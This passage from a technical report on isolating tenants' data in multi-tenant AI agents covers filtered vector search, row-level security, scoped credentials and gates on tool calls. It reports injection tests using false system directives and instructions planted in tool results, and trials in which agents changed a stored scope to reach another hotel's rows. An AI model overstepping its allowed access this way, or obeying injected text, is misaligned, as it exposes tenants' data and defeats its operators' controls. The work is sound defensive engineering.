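Amanbayev, Tsan and colleagues (2026), in *Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Vector Databases*, measured this effect on film and review data. They tested FAISS (a search library), Milvus (a specialised vector database) and pgvector (which adds vector search to the PostgreSQL database). Recall generally fell as fewer records matched the filter. In FAISS, excluded vectors shared a queue with permitted ones and could displace them.

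Milvus largely avoided the problem by keeping a separate queue for each kind. If the filter excludes more than 93% of the vectors, Milvus skips the graph and compares the question with every permitted vector. This exact search took 1 to 5 milliseconds on a typical segment of data and missed nothing. With 15 or more tenants of equal size, each would own less than 7% of the index, so a tenant filter would normally trigger the exact search. OpenSearch, an open-source search engine, also switches to exact search when the permitted set is small.

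These results qualify the advice of Arceo and Narsing. They recommend pgvector, Qdrant and Milvus because, they say, databases that filter during the search keep perfect recall at any size. They give a recall of 1.000 for such databases, but their table of measurements covers only filtering after the search. Amanbayev and colleagues support the claim for Milvus but not for pgvector, which often searched the vector index first and filtered the results afterwards, sometimes even when an exact search would have found every match about as quickly.

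According to the pgvector documentation, which pgEdge reproduces, an HNSW search collects 40 candidates by default. If 10% of rows match the filter, about four candidates remain after filtering. A tenant with 1% of the rows would get 0.4 matching rows on average. The documentation suggests an ordinary index on the filter column, which can often provide a fast exact search. Since version 0.8.0, pgvector can also keep scanning until it has enough matching rows or reaches a limit, as pgEdge's *Iterative Index Scans* explains, but the operator has to enable this.

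When pgvector has poor recall, the database returns too few of Acorn's rows, but it still returns none of Birch's as long as the query contains the tenant condition. Row-level security can add that condition inside the database, so developers don't have to remember it in every query.

The names of filter settings can be misleading. In Microsoft's *Add a filter to a vector query in Azure AI Search*, "preFilter" applies the filter while the search travels through the graph. Microsoft recommends it as the default and rates its recall as very high. "strictPostFilter" applies the filter only after the search has chosen its overall best results, so it can return nothing. An operator can check how many documents a setting misses by comparing its results with an exact search of a small tenant's documents.

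### Why filtering after the search finds so little

Suppose Acorn owns 1% of the chunks in a shared index and a chunk's rank doesn't depend on its owner. Each of the top five results then has a 1% chance of being Acorn's. If a filter removes other tenants' chunks after the search, it leaves nothing in about 95% of Acorn's searches (0.99^5 ≈ 0.95).

Fetching more results helps only gradually. Twenty-five results contain 0.25 of Acorn's chunks on average, and about 78% of searches still return none. To expect five of Acorn's chunks, the system must fetch 5 ÷ 0.01 = 500 results. For a tenant with 0.1% of the index, it must fetch 5,000.

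Arceo and Narsing measured the decline with sqlite-vec, a small database extension that they treat as unable to filter during the search. Their system fetched five times as many results as it needed and then removed other tenants' chunks. They report Recall@5, which counts only the top five results.

| Chunks in the index | Recall@5 | Time added by the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.74 ms |
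| 1,000 | 0.100 | 0.79 ms |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 1.00 ms |
| 50,000 | 0.002 | 2.95 ms |

At 50,000 chunks, the filter still leaked nothing and took less than 3 milliseconds, but the search found almost none of what the user needed. A tenfold increase in the index cut recall to exactly a tenth, roughly as expected if one tenant's collection stays the same size while the others grow. Such regular figures probably reflect uniform test data. They illustrate the mechanism well, but recall in a real system would vary more between questions.

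In practice, a chunk's rank is usually at least slightly related to its owner. A question that names one of Acorn's customers tends to bring up Acorn's documents. Amanbayev and colleagues measure this by dividing the share of a question's nearest neighbours that pass the filter by the share of the whole index that passes it. If Acorn owns 1% of the index but 20% of the chunks nearest to a question, the ratio r is 20, and five results would contain about one of Acorn's chunks, instead of the 0.05 expected if rank were unrelated to owner. They convert the ratio to a score between −1 and 1 with the formula (r − 1) ÷ (r + 1), which gives about 0.90 here.

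In the film data, the average score was close to zero, but scores varied widely between questions, and questions with low scores had lower recall. The study filtered by ratings and votes rather than by owner, so an operator would have to calculate the score for its own tenants. Documents from two firms that both sell office chairs will probably compete for the same places in the results.

Filtering after the search works best when most documents pass the filter, according to *Benchmarking Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search Algorithms on Transformer-based Embedding Vectors* (2025). For example, nearly all staff may be allowed to read a company handbook. On a shared system, few documents usually pass a tenant's filter, since each tenant owns a small part of the index.

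Missing documents can also do harm. If the agent fails to find Acorn's duplicate invoice, it may tell the employee that there is none, and the dental practice won't get its money back. Empty results also pressure developers to add a broader search, and secondary calls like that tend to lack a filter.

### The filter has to run before any model reads the text

Filtering after the search still protects Birch if it happens before the orchestrator builds the prompt. The model never reads Birch's invoice, although the invoice is briefly in the orchestrator's memory, where a debugging log might record it.

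Removing Birch's data from the finished answer is a much weaker measure than filtering it out before the model reads it. *Permit* (2026) lists both filtering retrieved documents and redacting the final output as typical ways to control access in retrieval systems. But by the time redaction runs, the model may already have issued a refund, saved a note or applied Birch's refund period to Acorn's invoice. Telling the model to ignore other tenants' documents has the same weakness, because the model must read them to follow the instruction.

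Developers can get the order wrong without noticing if the system uses more than one model. Some systems use another model to summarise the search results before the main model sees them. If the filter runs after that step, it receives a summary that may combine facts from Acorn and Birch and so has no single owner. A reranker, a model that reorders search results by relevance, poses a smaller risk if it returns only scores. Even then, text in a Birch document could influence which of Acorn's documents come first. Filtering before either model runs avoids both problems.

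Systems that follow links from one record to related ones need to repeat the authorisation check at each link. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a method, Retrieval Pivot, that does this at every step through a graph. Without the repeated check, a search can start at a permitted record and reach another tenant's data, as can a join that filters only the first table.

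### Copied permissions and live checks

A filter can read permissions from a copy in the index or request them from the system that holds the original document. A preview version of Microsoft's Azure AI Search uses a copy. It transfers document permissions from a storage service to the search index and filters queries by the user's identity. Because the permissions are in the index, the database can apply them during the search without extra requests. However, synchronising the copy with the original can go wrong, as with Birch's price list.

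A live check uses current permissions but takes time, since the software has to check each candidate. It also normally runs after the search has chosen its candidates, so it has the same recall problem as any other late filter. Finding five permitted chunks for a tenant with 1% of the index could take 500 checks.

Combining the two methods avoids most of this overhead. The database filters by the copied permissions during the search, and the orchestrator then checks the five chunks it has selected against the source system's current permissions. This would catch the price list that Birch no longer shares. It would miss a document that Birch shared this morning if the copied permissions still exclude Acorn, but that error hides data instead of leaking it. If the source system does not respond, the orchestrator should drop the chunk.

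### What Arceo and Narsing measured

The best direct evidence for filtering comes from an experiment that Arceo and Narsing published in May 2026. They built their design into OGX (formerly Llama Stack), an open-source framework for running agents. The experiment used three synthetic tenants, which represented finance, engineering and legal departments.

The experiment compared four configurations, with the filter (called "gating" in the paper) either on or off, and the loop that runs the agent's searches and tools either on the user's side or on the server. Each configuration received the 300 probes for another tenant's documents, along with 300 legitimate queries and 90 prompt injection probes. The injection probes included attempts to override instructions, impersonate someone with another role and exploit debugging features.

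| Configuration | Cross-tenant probes that leaked | Injection probes that leaked |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, loop on the user's side | 98–100% | 72 of 90 |
| No filter, loop on the server | 98–100% | 56 of 90 |
| Filter, loop on the user's side | 0 | 0 of 90 |
| Filter, loop on the server | 0 | 0 of 90 |

The filter made the difference wherever the loop ran. Running the loop on the server still matters because, if the user's software decides which search to call, someone can alter it to call an unfiltered one. The zero result holds against a hostile user only if the server enforces the filter.

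Zero leaks in 300 independent random trials would still be consistent with a true leak rate of up to about 1%. These probes were not really independent, because they all passed through the same filter code, which returns the same output for the same tag and identity. The result is strong evidence that this code works on correctly tagged documents, but it is little evidence about searches that take a different route through the software.

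Without a filter, the injection probes leaked less often than the ordinary probes, and Arceo and Narsing attribute these leaks to normal retrieval by relevance. With a filter, the wording of the prompt had no effect because the database never returned the forbidden text. The injection probes did not test whether an injection could make an agent misuse its tools.

The leak rate without a filter also depends on the test. In a separate benchmark with artificial vectors that made different tenants' documents about 95% similar, 52% of unfiltered queries leaked. Filtering there increased Precision@5, the share of returned results that are relevant, from 0.200 to 0.433. Most of this gain probably comes from returning fewer results, because a separate index for each tenant also excluded other tenants' chunks but had a precision of only 0.200.

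Filtering added about 19 milliseconds to a search. Contacting the authentication server took about 14, finding the tenant's store about 5, and evaluating the policy less than 1. An answer from the commercial model took 3 to 7 seconds, so users would not notice the delay. But the authentication service was a simple stand-in, and a company's real identity provider could be slower.

Moving the loop to the server added far more delay, about 3 seconds per request in tests that waited for the complete answer. With filtering and 25 simultaneous requests, throughput fell from 5.4 to 4.2 queries per second when the loop ran on the user's side, but rose from 2.2 to 2.6 when it ran on the server. Arceo and Narsing say filtering did not reduce throughput, and the differences may be noise, given how much the commercial model's response times varied.

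### A guarantee that depends on correct tags

Arceo and Narsing also claim, beyond what they measured, that the design prevents leakage for any set of queries if four assumptions hold. The first, a pessimistic one, is that the model may leak anything it reads. The other three are that the authentication provider matches every user to the right tenant, that each document gets a correct and permanent owner tag when it enters the index, and that the database applies filters correctly.

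If these three conditions hold, the guarantee follows almost by definition, because a filter that correctly compares the right user with the right owner will not return anyone else's documents. But these are exactly the conditions that bugs break, as the group name with Arabic-Indic digits, the misfiled batch of invoices and the keyword search without a tenant condition show.

OGX checks the results again after every search, which gives some protection if the database ignores a filter. This second check does not help with a wrong tag or a wrong identity, because it relies on the same information as the first. None of the reported experiments included a mislabelled document or a misidentified user, so the zero leak rate does not measure how often such faults will occur or how much data they will expose. A refund service that uses the billing database does not depend on the index's tags, which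 is one reason to also keep a check at the action boundary.

Permanent tags also cause problems when documents change owners. If Birch sells its chair business to Acorn, thousands of invoices may need a new owner. An operator whose design forbids changing tags would have to import those documents again and make sure the old copies are gone.

### Separate models and contexts that expire

An operator can avoid relying on a shared filter by giving each tenant its own stack. *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, January 2026) combines this with short-lived contexts. Each department has its own model instance, its own vector store and its own access rules. When a session ends, the software deletes the conversation, the uploaded documents and the vectors it computed from them.

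Separate stores keep Birch's invoices out of reach of an ordinary search by Acorn. Deleting the context limits how long a stray document can affect later requests, and it would also help the outside accountant if the session ended whenever the accountant switched from Birch to Acorn. Deletion would not prevent the first wrong answer or refund, which can happen seconds after the leak.

Giving every tenant its own model is expensive. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the hardware for each instance of a large model can cost tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars. The benefit is less clear, because a model does not normally retain data from one request to the next. A separate model makes more sense if the operator has trained it on a tenant's private documents or wants to rule out leaks through a shared inference cache.

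Zhang and colleagues tested their design with three departments: human resources, finance, and research and development. They asked one department's model for another's secrets, such as staff salaries, and report that no prompt succeeded. They do not give the number of prompts, so the result is hard to judge.

Their tests of the surrounding infrastructure did find leaks. Two of 35 attempts to compromise a vector database's credentials succeeded, and two of 20 log entries exposed data across tenants. The defences' combined success rate of 92% therefore measures how well credentials and logs were protected, not how well the model keeps secrets. The log leaks matter more here because they show that data can leak through a shared logging service even when tenants have separate models and databases.

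The deletion mechanism has a reported success rate of 76.75%, but this figure is not very informative. It is the plain average of four rates:

| Test | Failures | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting local files when the program crashes | 3 of 30 | 90% |
| Deleting data on the server when the network or server fails | 4 of 30 | 87% |
| Preventing screen capture | Assumed, not measured | 50% |
| Deleting on time despite delays | 2 of 10 | 80% |

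The claim that half of all screen images were open to capture was an estimate, unrelated to whether the software deletes a context. Excluding that estimate, deletion succeeded in 61 of 70 trials, or about 87%. This rate does not describe normal operation, because the trials involved crashes, lost connections and frozen programs. The failures show what a designer has to fix. For example, the program sent its request to delete server data only once, so a lost connection could leave the data in place.

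Zhang and colleagues leave to future research how deletion interacts with retrieval, including from vector stores and caches of search results. These stores and caches often have to outlast a session, since a billing agent still needs last month's invoices the next day. If an import job has put a Birch invoice into Acorn's store, deleting the conversation removes the invoice from the context, but the next search can bring it back.

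## Taking the choice of tenant away from the model

Filtering a search does not protect data that an agent fetches in other ways. A billing agent also has tools that list payments, look up invoices and issue refunds, and each must use the right tenant's records. Usually, the tool takes a tenant identifier as an *argument*, an input that the caller supplies. It checks that the user is allowed to access that tenant's data, then returns the tenant's rows.

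Baig and colleagues call this pattern parameter-mediated authorisation. They consider it safe in conventional software, where an attacker could substitute a different identifier only by changing the program's code or stealing the user's credential. With an agent, an attacker can do so by misleading the model.

### How far a wrong tenant argument reaches

Suppose the outside accountant keeps the books of 40 firms, including Acorn and Birch, and is working on Acorn's overdue invoices. An old note in the conversation mentions Birch, and the model puts Birch's identifier in its request. The invoice tool checks which firms the accountant may access, correctly finds Birch among them, and returns Birch's invoices.

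Baig and colleagues give a formula for what an agent can reach when it acts for a user p:

Reachable(p) = ⋃ Rows(t), over all t ∈ E(p)

E(p) is the user's entitlement, Rows(t) is the set of rows that belong to tenant t, and ⋃ combines the sets into one. If each of the accountant's 40 clients has 2,000 invoices, the task concerns at most 2,000 invoices, but a misled model can fetch all 80,000.

For the Acorn employee, E(p) contains only Acorn, so the same check keeps Birch's invoices away from her. The danger comes from the few users who are allowed to access many tenants. In the hotel system that Baig and colleagues studied, most users could access only a few hotels, but people who managed a portfolio of hotels could access far more.

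Some definitions of a confused deputy would not cover the accountant's case. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the problem as an agent using its own permissions to reach something the user is not allowed to access. Its example is an employee who asks for everyone's salaries and gets them because the agent has access to the personnel database. But the accountant is allowed to read Birch's invoices, so a monitor that only checks whether users exceed their permissions would miss this case.

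Checking the form of the argument doesn't help either. Each tool has a *schema*, a formal description of the inputs it accepts, and software can reject a request that doesn't match it. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) points out that a schema can be used to reject a malformed account number but can't show whether a well-formed one is authorised. Birch's identifier is as well formed as Acorn's, so a schema check would accept either.

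An operator could instead tell the model to request only Acorn's records. But that instruction would be one more piece of text in the context, and it might not override whatever misled the model. Even if it nearly always worked, a busy system could still make regular mistakes. If the model got the tenant wrong once in 10,000 requests and the system handled 50,000 a day, it would fetch the wrong firm's data about five times a day.

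### Removing the argument

Baig and colleagues propose that no tool should accept an argument that selects a tenant. In their hotel system, the tool that lists reservations takes a status, a start date and a maximum number of results, but no hotel. An invoice tool built the same way would take a date range and a payment status, so a model trying to fetch Birch's invoices would have no argument for specifying Birch.

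An invoice number can still point to another tenant's record, so the software that runs the query also has to restrict it to permitted rows.

For a tool that has to act on one of several tenants, Baig and colleagues suggest a separate tool that lists the user's tenants, followed by a selection that the server checks against the entitlement. But if the model makes the selection, it can again reach all 40 of the accountant's clients. It is safer for the accountant to choose the client from a menu that the model cannot operate.

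### Taking the scope from a signed credential

Without a tenant argument, the server must get the request's *scope*, the set of tenants whose rows the request may reach, from a source the model cannot influence. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* calls it circular to let a model produce or widen its own scope, because text that corrupts the model's request could also corrupt the scope.

The server usually reads the user's tenants from the token that the user receives at login. The identity provider writes the tenants into the token and digitally signs it, and the server verifies the signature with the provider's public key. Other software may be able to read the token, but changing its contents invalidates the signature, and only the provider can produce a new one.

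AWS describes a configuration service that reads the tenant identifier from a validated token and never accepts it from the request's parameters. Developers with existing tools may prefer a smaller change. Genkit's *MCP Toolbox for Databases* documents a feature that fills chosen tool inputs, such as the user and the tenant, with values from the token. The query keeps its tenant parameter, but the model no longer supplies the value.

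The server also has to ignore any other statement of identity in the request. Web requests carry headers, short fields that software along the way can add, and some applications trust a header that names the user. Baig and colleagues' gateway deletes all such headers from incoming requests. In a test, the deployed server rejected all seven kinds of bad credential they tried, including expired tokens, unsigned tokens and tokens with an extra tenant added after signing. They did not test whether it accepts a valid token.

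Baig and colleagues refuse the whole token if any entry in it is malformed. Skipping the entry would only take access away from the user, but they argue that this would look like an ordinary bug and take a long time to diagnose. They made one exception after the rule locked out a legitimate user. If an entry is for a parent group that grants no access, the software now skips and records it and honours the others, because an administrator can easily add someone to such a group.

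### Filtering inside the database

The server still has to apply the scope to every query. If each tool has its own filter, a developer will eventually forget to add one, so the filter belongs in a lower layer that all tools share, preferably the database, where enforcement is strongest.

Several databases provide this through row-level security. Microsoft's *Row-level security* describes how, in SQL Server, an administrator attaches a rule to a table and the database applies it whenever anyone uses the table. A filter rule hides other tenants' rows from reads, updates and deletions, as if every query ended with a condition such as "tenant is 42". A block rule makes a forbidden write fail with an error.

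Where all users share one database login, the rule compares each row with the user or tenant that the application has recorded in the database session. The server would record "Acorn" for the Acorn employee. A query for all invoices would return only Acorn's, and an attempt to insert an invoice for Birch would fail.

This protection depends on nobody changing the record during the session. According to Microsoft's *sp_set_session_context*, any user can set such values for their own session, but a read-only flag fixes a value until the connection ends. An operator should set the flag, particularly if an agent can write its own queries.

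The server also has to record the right identity. An agent's tool server has its own login, which contains no information about the accountant, so a rule based only on that login would treat every user alike. Oracle A-Team's *End to end identity propagation for Oracle Database Tools MCP Server* shows how Oracle's server passes the end user's identity and roles to the database separately from the login that runs the query.

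Databases without row-level security can approximate it. Baig and colleagues use MySQL, which lacks the feature, so they designed a set of *views*, stored queries that behave like tables. Each view returns only rows within the session's scope. The application's account can read the views but not the underlying tables, so a query that names a table directly fails with an error. This is weaker than SQL Server's version because MySQL can't make the variable that holds the scope read-only.

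### Exceptions to row-level security

An operator can turn on row-level security and still leave gaps. PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies* explains that row-level security is off for a table until someone enables it. Once it is enabled, a table with no rules safely returns nothing. But superusers and accounts with a special bypass attribute always skip the rules, and a table's owner normally does too.

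Developers can easily overlook the exemption for table owners. They often create the tables with the same account that the application later uses, so the rules look correct but have no effect on the agent's queries. PostgreSQL's "force" option subjects the owner to the rules. Cockroach Labs' *Multi-Tenant AI Agents* (2026) recommends the same option for its CockroachDB database, but warns that administrators remain exempt. An agent should therefore connect through an account that neither owns the tables nor administers the database.

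A few operations reveal hidden rows indirectly. PostgreSQL's checks for duplicate keys cover all rows, even those the user can't see. If invoice numbers must be unique across all firms, an Acorn employee whose new invoice is rejected as a duplicate learns that another firm has used the number. In Microsoft's example, a query divides by a colleague's salary minus 100,000. The row stays hidden, but a division-by-zero error reveals that the salary is exactly 100,000. Such queries are possible only if the user or the agent can write free-form SQL, which is a reason to offer tools with fixed queries.

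Row-level security also enforces whatever scope it receives, even if the scope is wrong. Cockroach Labs claims that an agent cannot bypass such a rule even when someone persuades it to call a tool with attacker-controlled parameters. But the sample tool in the same post takes the tenant identifier as its first argument and uses it to set the scope. If a developer gave a model that function unchanged, the model could pass Birch's identifier and the database would return Birch's rows, as designed. The sample has no entitlement check either, so the model could reach every tenant, not just those on the accountant's list.

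The same sample shows why enforcement belongs in the database. Its query has no tenant condition of its own, although a comment in the code describes one as an extra precaution. The omission does no harm because row-level security is in place.

### Filtering in one module

Teams that cannot alter the database can still put the filter in a single piece of application code and make every query pass through it. Baig and colleagues' module builds each query from parts the tool's author specifies and always adds the tenant condition. It cannot build a query without a user's entitlement, and it has no setting that turns the filter off. The function that runs queries accepts only those the module has built. If a developer passes it ordinary SQL text, the program stops with an error.

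This prevents forgotten filters about as well as the database does. The two designs differ when code bypasses the module by opening its own database connection.

| | Rules or views in the database | Single application module |
|---|---|---|
| A developer forgets the tenant condition | The database applies it anyway | The module adds it; a hand-written query causes an error |
| Code connects without using the module | The database refuses, or returns only rows within the session's scope | The code can read every tenant's rows |
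| Work required | A rule or view for each table, and restricted accounts | Changes to the application only |

In the module design, the application's account can read every tenant's data, and only the application's code filters it. A debugging script, a new reporting job or a library with its own connection can expose all tenants' data at once if it bypasses the module. Baig and colleagues analysed their server's code and found that every tool with database access used the module. That analysis covers only one version of the code, so it must be repeated after each change.

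Their production system uses the module because changing the production database requires formal approval. They tried the views only on a local copy of the schema, where a direct query to a table failed as intended. Their server will not start until the operator chooses one of the two modes, since a default would leave that decision to whoever wrote the configuration code.

Product names don't always make clear which design a team is getting. Microsoft's *Implement row-level security with session context in Data API builder* describes a tool that offers both. Its "database policies" are conditions that the tool adds to queries. Another option passes the user's details to SQL Server, which filters the rows with row-level security. An administrator who chose "database policies" because of the name might believe that the database enforces them.

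### Covering the joined tables

The scope must apply to every tenant-owned table in a query, including joined tables such as the hotels' shared guest registry. Baig and colleagues' module adds the tenant condition to each of them and rejects tables not on an approved list.

Row-level security automatically covers a joined table only if that table has its own rule. An operator who protects the invoices but forgets the customer records can still leak data through a join. Copies of a table may need their own rules too. For example, SQL Server can keep earlier versions of each row in a history table, and Microsoft warns that a rule on the current table does not extend to it. An operator can find these gaps by listing all tables that have a tenant column but no rule.

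### Narrowing the scope to the working tenant

With these steps in place, every row the agent reads belongs to a tenant in the user's entitlement. Baig and colleagues state that this guarantee does not necessarily limit reads to the one tenant a session is meant to concern.

The gap is serious for the outside accountant. If the scope covers everything the accountant is entitled to see, a request for overdue invoices that doesn't name a firm returns rows from all 40 clients, and the model has to pick out Acorn's. Removing the tenant argument would then have made contamination routine. The log would not help much, because Baig and colleagues' version records which tables a query used but not which tenants it was limited to.

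The remedy is to replace the entitlement with the working tenant. If w is the firm that the accountant has selected, the formula becomes:

Reachable(p, w) = Rows(w), where w ∈ E(p)

The accountant picks Acorn on the screen before the task starts. The server checks that Acorn is in the entitlement and then issues a credential, or sets a session value, that contains only Acorn. The model takes no part in this. The agent can now reach 2,000 of the 80,000 invoices the accountant may read.

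*Multi-tenant isolation*, a practitioner's guide, recommends that a user with several tenants hold a token for only one at a time. Switching should require a new login or the user's explicit consent. It should also start a new context, since a narrower scope does not remove Birch's invoices already in the conversation.

An operator can limit access to one tenant in the infrastructure in front of the tools. HKU SPACE's *How Axonius built secure multi-tenant AI agents on Bedrock AgentCore* describes software that intercepts each tool call, reads the user's token, and exchanges it for a short-lived credential that works for only one tenant. The tool never holds a credential for any other tenant, so a faulty query cannot expose another tenant's data. This is more robust than filtering results from a broad credential, but it depends on the exchange picking the right tenant.

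The narrow scope must still apply when one agent hands work to another. Surapani and colleagues describe a case in which a user authorises an agent only to summarise invoices from an inbox. One message contains text that asks for a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that its own authority was read-only. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays, because it has no way to detect the original limit. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) lists the same weakness among its main threats: if a helper agent has more authority than its task needs, compromising it does damage beyond the task.

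In the accountant's case, a helper agent should receive the credential for Acorn only, not the one for all 40 firms. AWS's *Introducing and applying tenant context* advises designers to identify the tenant at login and pass that identity through the system in a signed token. If each agent forwards the token unchanged, no agent has to keep track of the limit or include it in its instructions to the next.

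Narrowing the scope restricts users with legitimate work across tenants. The accountant may want to compare late payments at all 40 clients, which a single request can't do if it is limited to one firm. An operator could let the accountant select several firms for a particular report, so that a person decides to widen the scope. Ordinary software could also run the report for each firm and combine the totals without showing the model any invoices.

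### Testing the tool designs on real models

Baig and colleagues tested how much the tenant argument matters in an experiment with 373 trials, which they published in September 2026. Each trial gave an agent a task at one hotel on behalf of a user who could reach three. The agent had no database credential of its own. The team compared three designs:

- a tool with a hotel argument, which the server checked against the user's entitlement
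- the same tool without the argument, limited to the hotel in the session's scope
- the tool with the argument, plus a standing instruction never to retrieve another hotel's data

The experiment used eight model configurations from five providers. A trial counted as a leak if a tool result contained a row from any hotel other than the working one. The team checked this in the server's log, since an agent's account of its actions may be wrong.

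In the most revealing trials, the user gave a plausible reason for wanting another hotel's figures, such as preparing a comparison between properties.

| Design | Trials with a plausible request | Trials with an observed attempt | Trials in which the tool returned another hotel's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked hotel argument | 41 | 26 | 26 |
| No hotel argument | 56 | 24 | 0 |
| Checked argument plus instruction | 33 | 0 | 0 |

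With the checked argument, the server granted all 26 attempts. The other 15 trials were safe only because the models did not try. Some agents noticed the problem but didn't act on it. One asked the user to confirm that they had clearance, but included the other hotel's figures in the same answer.

Whether these 26 cases are failures depends on the task. The user was allowed to see all three hotels and had asked for the comparison, so a hotel manager might consider the result good service. The trials show that the server's check cannot distinguish a wanted comparison from an unwanted one, because both produce the same valid request.

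With the argument removed, agents could not use the tool to request another hotel's rows. The 24 recorded attempts are a minimum, because in some trials the interface left an agent no way to make an attempt that the log could record. In 12 of the 56 trials, agents bypassed the interface and obtained another hotel's rows. They could do this because the test stored the scope where they could change it, so a real system has to sign the scope.

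The standing instruction also produced no leaks, but the evidence for it is weaker. For 0 leaks in 33 trials, Baig and colleagues give an upper 95% confidence bound of 10% on the leak rate. An instruction that failed in 1% of trials would still have about a 72% chance of producing no leaks in 33 trials (0.99^33 ≈ 0.72).

The result also comes from only a few models. Fifteen of the 33 trials used versions of GPT-5.6, which had refused the same request in all 15 trials without the instruction, so these trials can't show whether the instruction helps. The other 18 used Claude Opus 5, which fetched the other hotel's data in all 18 trials without the instruction and in none with it. That is a large effect, but with only 18 trials, the upper bound on the rate with the instruction is still about 18%. The team did not test the instruction on the older GPT model or on Gemini, which complied most often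 with injected commands.

### How much the models differed

The team also tried two blunt attacks. One put a command disguised as a privileged system directive in the user's message. The other put an instruction in a guest's note that the tool returned. The table shows how often each model obtained another hotel's data when the tool accepted a hotel argument and the prompt had no protective rule.

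| Model | Plausible request | False system directive | Instruction in a guest's note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 18 of 18 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 3 of 3 | 18 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 of 3 | 18 of 18 | 9 of 18 |
| GPT-5.6 (three versions) | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Two small open models | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

Across both attacks, 46 of 132 trials (35%) leaked data, but this average does not represent any one model. Claude Opus 5 resisted every attack but fetched the other hotel's data whenever the request sounded reasonable. GPT-5.4 mini always obeyed the false directive and ignored the guest's note every time. Testing only one kind of message would have misled an operator about either model.

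The results also changed between model generations from the same company. The three GPT-5.6 versions refused everything, but an operator who switched from them to another model might reintroduce the leak without changing any code. The choice of model matters much less in designs that don't accept a tenant argument, because the server sets the limit.

The samples for some models, especially the two open models, are too small to support a rate. The study is a preprint about one company's system, and three of its four authors work for that company. The percentages for individual models probably won't hold in other systems, but the finding that a server will grant a valid request within the entitlement should, because it follows from how the check works.

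### What the filter costs in the database

Filtering is slower when a user is allowed to access several tenants, because the database has to compare each row's tenant with a list. In a test with three hotels, Baig and colleagues found that the median query took 101 milliseconds with one way of writing this comparison and 5,781 milliseconds with another.

The slow form applied a function to the tenant column to check whether each row's tenant was in the user's list. The database could not use the index to find the right rows directly, so it scanned the whole index. The fast form turned the user's list into a small temporary table and looked up each entry in the index. Both returned the same rows. Writing the list directly into the query was slightly faster, at 81 milliseconds, but it requires the application to assemble the filter for each query, which enforcement in the database is meant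 to avoid.

The fast form needs an index on the tenant column. About a fifth of the tables the agent could use had no such index, so the database read those tables in full whichever form the team used. Anyone who adopts this design should check the indexes first, because the filter will run with every query.

The production module writes the list into the query, and the query's speed depended heavily on how many tenants the user could reach. The table compares this query with the form the database views would use.

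| Tenants in scope | Production module | Query form for database views |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 s | 0.2 s |
| 3 | 0.4 s | 0.4 s |
| 10 | 1.1 s | 0.9 s |
| 15 | 10.0 s | not measured |
| 20 | 10.1 s | 1.5 s |
| 30 | 10.8 s | not measured |

As the number of tenants grew from 10 to 15, the database stopped using the tenant index for the module's query and started from an index on deletion dates, so it had to examine far more rows. Baig and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a combined index on tenant and deletion date. The filter that hides deleted records also accounted for 346 of the 387 milliseconds that the module added to a simple query with three tenants.

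They expect a combined index to remove most of this overhead but could not test it, because their copy of the database was read-only. The jump therefore comes more from this database's indexes than from isolation in general. Another system might show the jump at a different number of tenants, or not at all.

On this system, an agent scoped to all 40 clients would probably take more than 10 seconds for each such query. Narrowing the scope to Acorn would avoid the jump in query time, although the module took 1.4 seconds for a single tenant, longer than it took for ten. The database views were faster in every case where the team measured both, so they would have been quicker here as well as safer.

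Doing without a connection pool adds further delay. Baig and colleagues' system spent 638 milliseconds on a new connection for each request, about 512 of them connecting and logging in and 126 setting the scope and a time limit. A pool would avoid most of the connection time but not the time spent setting the scope.

Connection pools are safer in some databases than in MySQL. Microsoft's *Limiting access to data using row level security* (2016) recommends session values for applications that share one login and pool their connections, and the read-only flag prevents a value from being changed until the connection returns to the pool. Cockroach Labs ties the tenant setting to a single transaction, a group of database operations that succeed or fail together. The database discards the setting when the transaction ends, so the next user of the connection cannot inherit it.

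If a developer forgets to set the tenant in Cockroach Labs' design, the rule compares each row with an empty value and no row matches. The same happens if the code finishes one transaction and continues with another on the same connection. The agent then reports that Acorn has no invoices. This is wrong but exposes nobody's data, and an employee who knows that the invoices exist will probably complain.

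## Checking each tool call before it runs

Limiting a database session to Acorn stops the agent's queries from reaching Birch's rows. But a billing agent also sends email and tells a payment company to move money, and a row filter has no effect on either. For these calls the operator needs a gate, which is the software that performs execution-time authorisation.

### From the proposal to the refund

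Suppose the model proposes a refund of $1,800 on invoice 4471. A complete gate handles the call like this:

1. The model writes a request that names the refund tool, the invoice number and the amount.
2. The gate intercepts the request before any other software acts on it.
3. The gate takes the verified user and the working tenant from the signed session. It takes the operation, the invoice number and the amount from the request.
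4. It looks up invoice 4471 in the billing database and reads the owner's name there.
5. A fixed policy compares these facts, then allows the call, denies it or refers it to a person.
6. The gate logs the decision, the facts and the rule that applied.
7. If the policy allowed the call, the gate releases a credential for this refund and the refund service pays.

The ownership lookup is the main check that keeps tenants apart, because a wrong tag in the search index does not change the billing database.

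A fixed policy makes the same decision whenever the facts are the same, because no model is involved. Surapani and colleagues argue that a system prompt can't replace such a policy. Better training makes a model propose fewer unauthorised calls, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will propose none, and it leaves no record of a decision.

Logging comes before the credential so that a crash can't leave an unlogged refund, though it may leave a log entry for a refund that never ran. If the gate denies a call by replying that the invoice belongs to another firm, the Acorn employee learns that the invoice number exists. "Invoice not found" is safer, provided the gate also gives that answer for numbers that don't exist.

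### A refund policy and three calls

The policy for Acorn's refunds can be short:

```
check_refund(session, call):
    user    = session.verified_user
    tenant  = session.working_tenant
    invoice = billing_database.find(call.invoice_number)

    if user, tenant or invoice is missing:      DENY
    if user may not issue refunds for tenant:   DENY
    if invoice.owner is not tenant:             DENY
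    if call.amount <= 0:                        DENY
    if call.amount > invoice.paid - invoice.refunded:   DENY
    if call.amount > 2000:                      ASK A PERSON
    otherwise:                                  ALLOW
```

An Acorn employee with permission to issue refunds is working on Acorn's accounts, and the model proposes three calls.

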